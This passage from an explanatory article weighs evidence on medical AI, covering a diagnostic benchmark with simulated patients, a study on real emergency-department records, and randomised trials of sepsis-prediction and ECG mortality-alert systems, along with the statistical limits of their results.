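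This is strong evidence that the system can work out a diagnosis step by step, and the margin is too wide for a few unfair cases to explain. Choosing which test to order is also closer to real practice than answering an exam question.

However, the patients were simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient outcomes. The published cases also all had a diagnosis to find, whereas many people who visit a doctor have nothing seriously wrong. A system that is excellent at finding rare diseases might order too many tests for them.

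Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an earlier study that included the records of real patients at a Boston emergency department. A reasoning model from OpenAI often outperformed doctors, and in one case it correctly identified a patient's history of lupus as the likely explanation for the illness. Those patients had already been treated, so the model's advice could not affect them. Microsoft has arranged a study of MAI-DxO with real patients at the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center.

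### Trials that counted deaths

A few trials have measured whether patients live longer when doctors receive a model's output. One of the earliest, published in 2017, tested a sepsis-prediction program on 142 intensive-care patients in San Francisco. Six of the 67 patients monitored with the program died in hospital, compared with 16 of the 75 in the comparison group. The result is encouraging, but with so few deaths, the true benefit could be much smaller.

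The best example so far comes from Taiwan. In 2024, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues reported on a neural network that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates the patient's risk of dying. The system warned the doctor when the risk was high. It predicts risk rather than diagnosing a disease, but it raises the same questions about opacity.

The randomised trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 hospital patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the true relative reduction in the risk of death could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk recordings, as expected if the warnings were responsible, and those patients received more intensive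 care.

Lin and colleagues could not fully explain how the alerts had reduced deaths. Doctors may have noticed heart problems sooner, or may have watched the flagged patients more closely. If the extra attention was the main reason, a simple warning score based on pulse and blood pressure might do as well as the network. The trial could not test this because it compared the alerts with ordinary care, just as the first large trial of the bispectral index did not compare it with a gas alarm.
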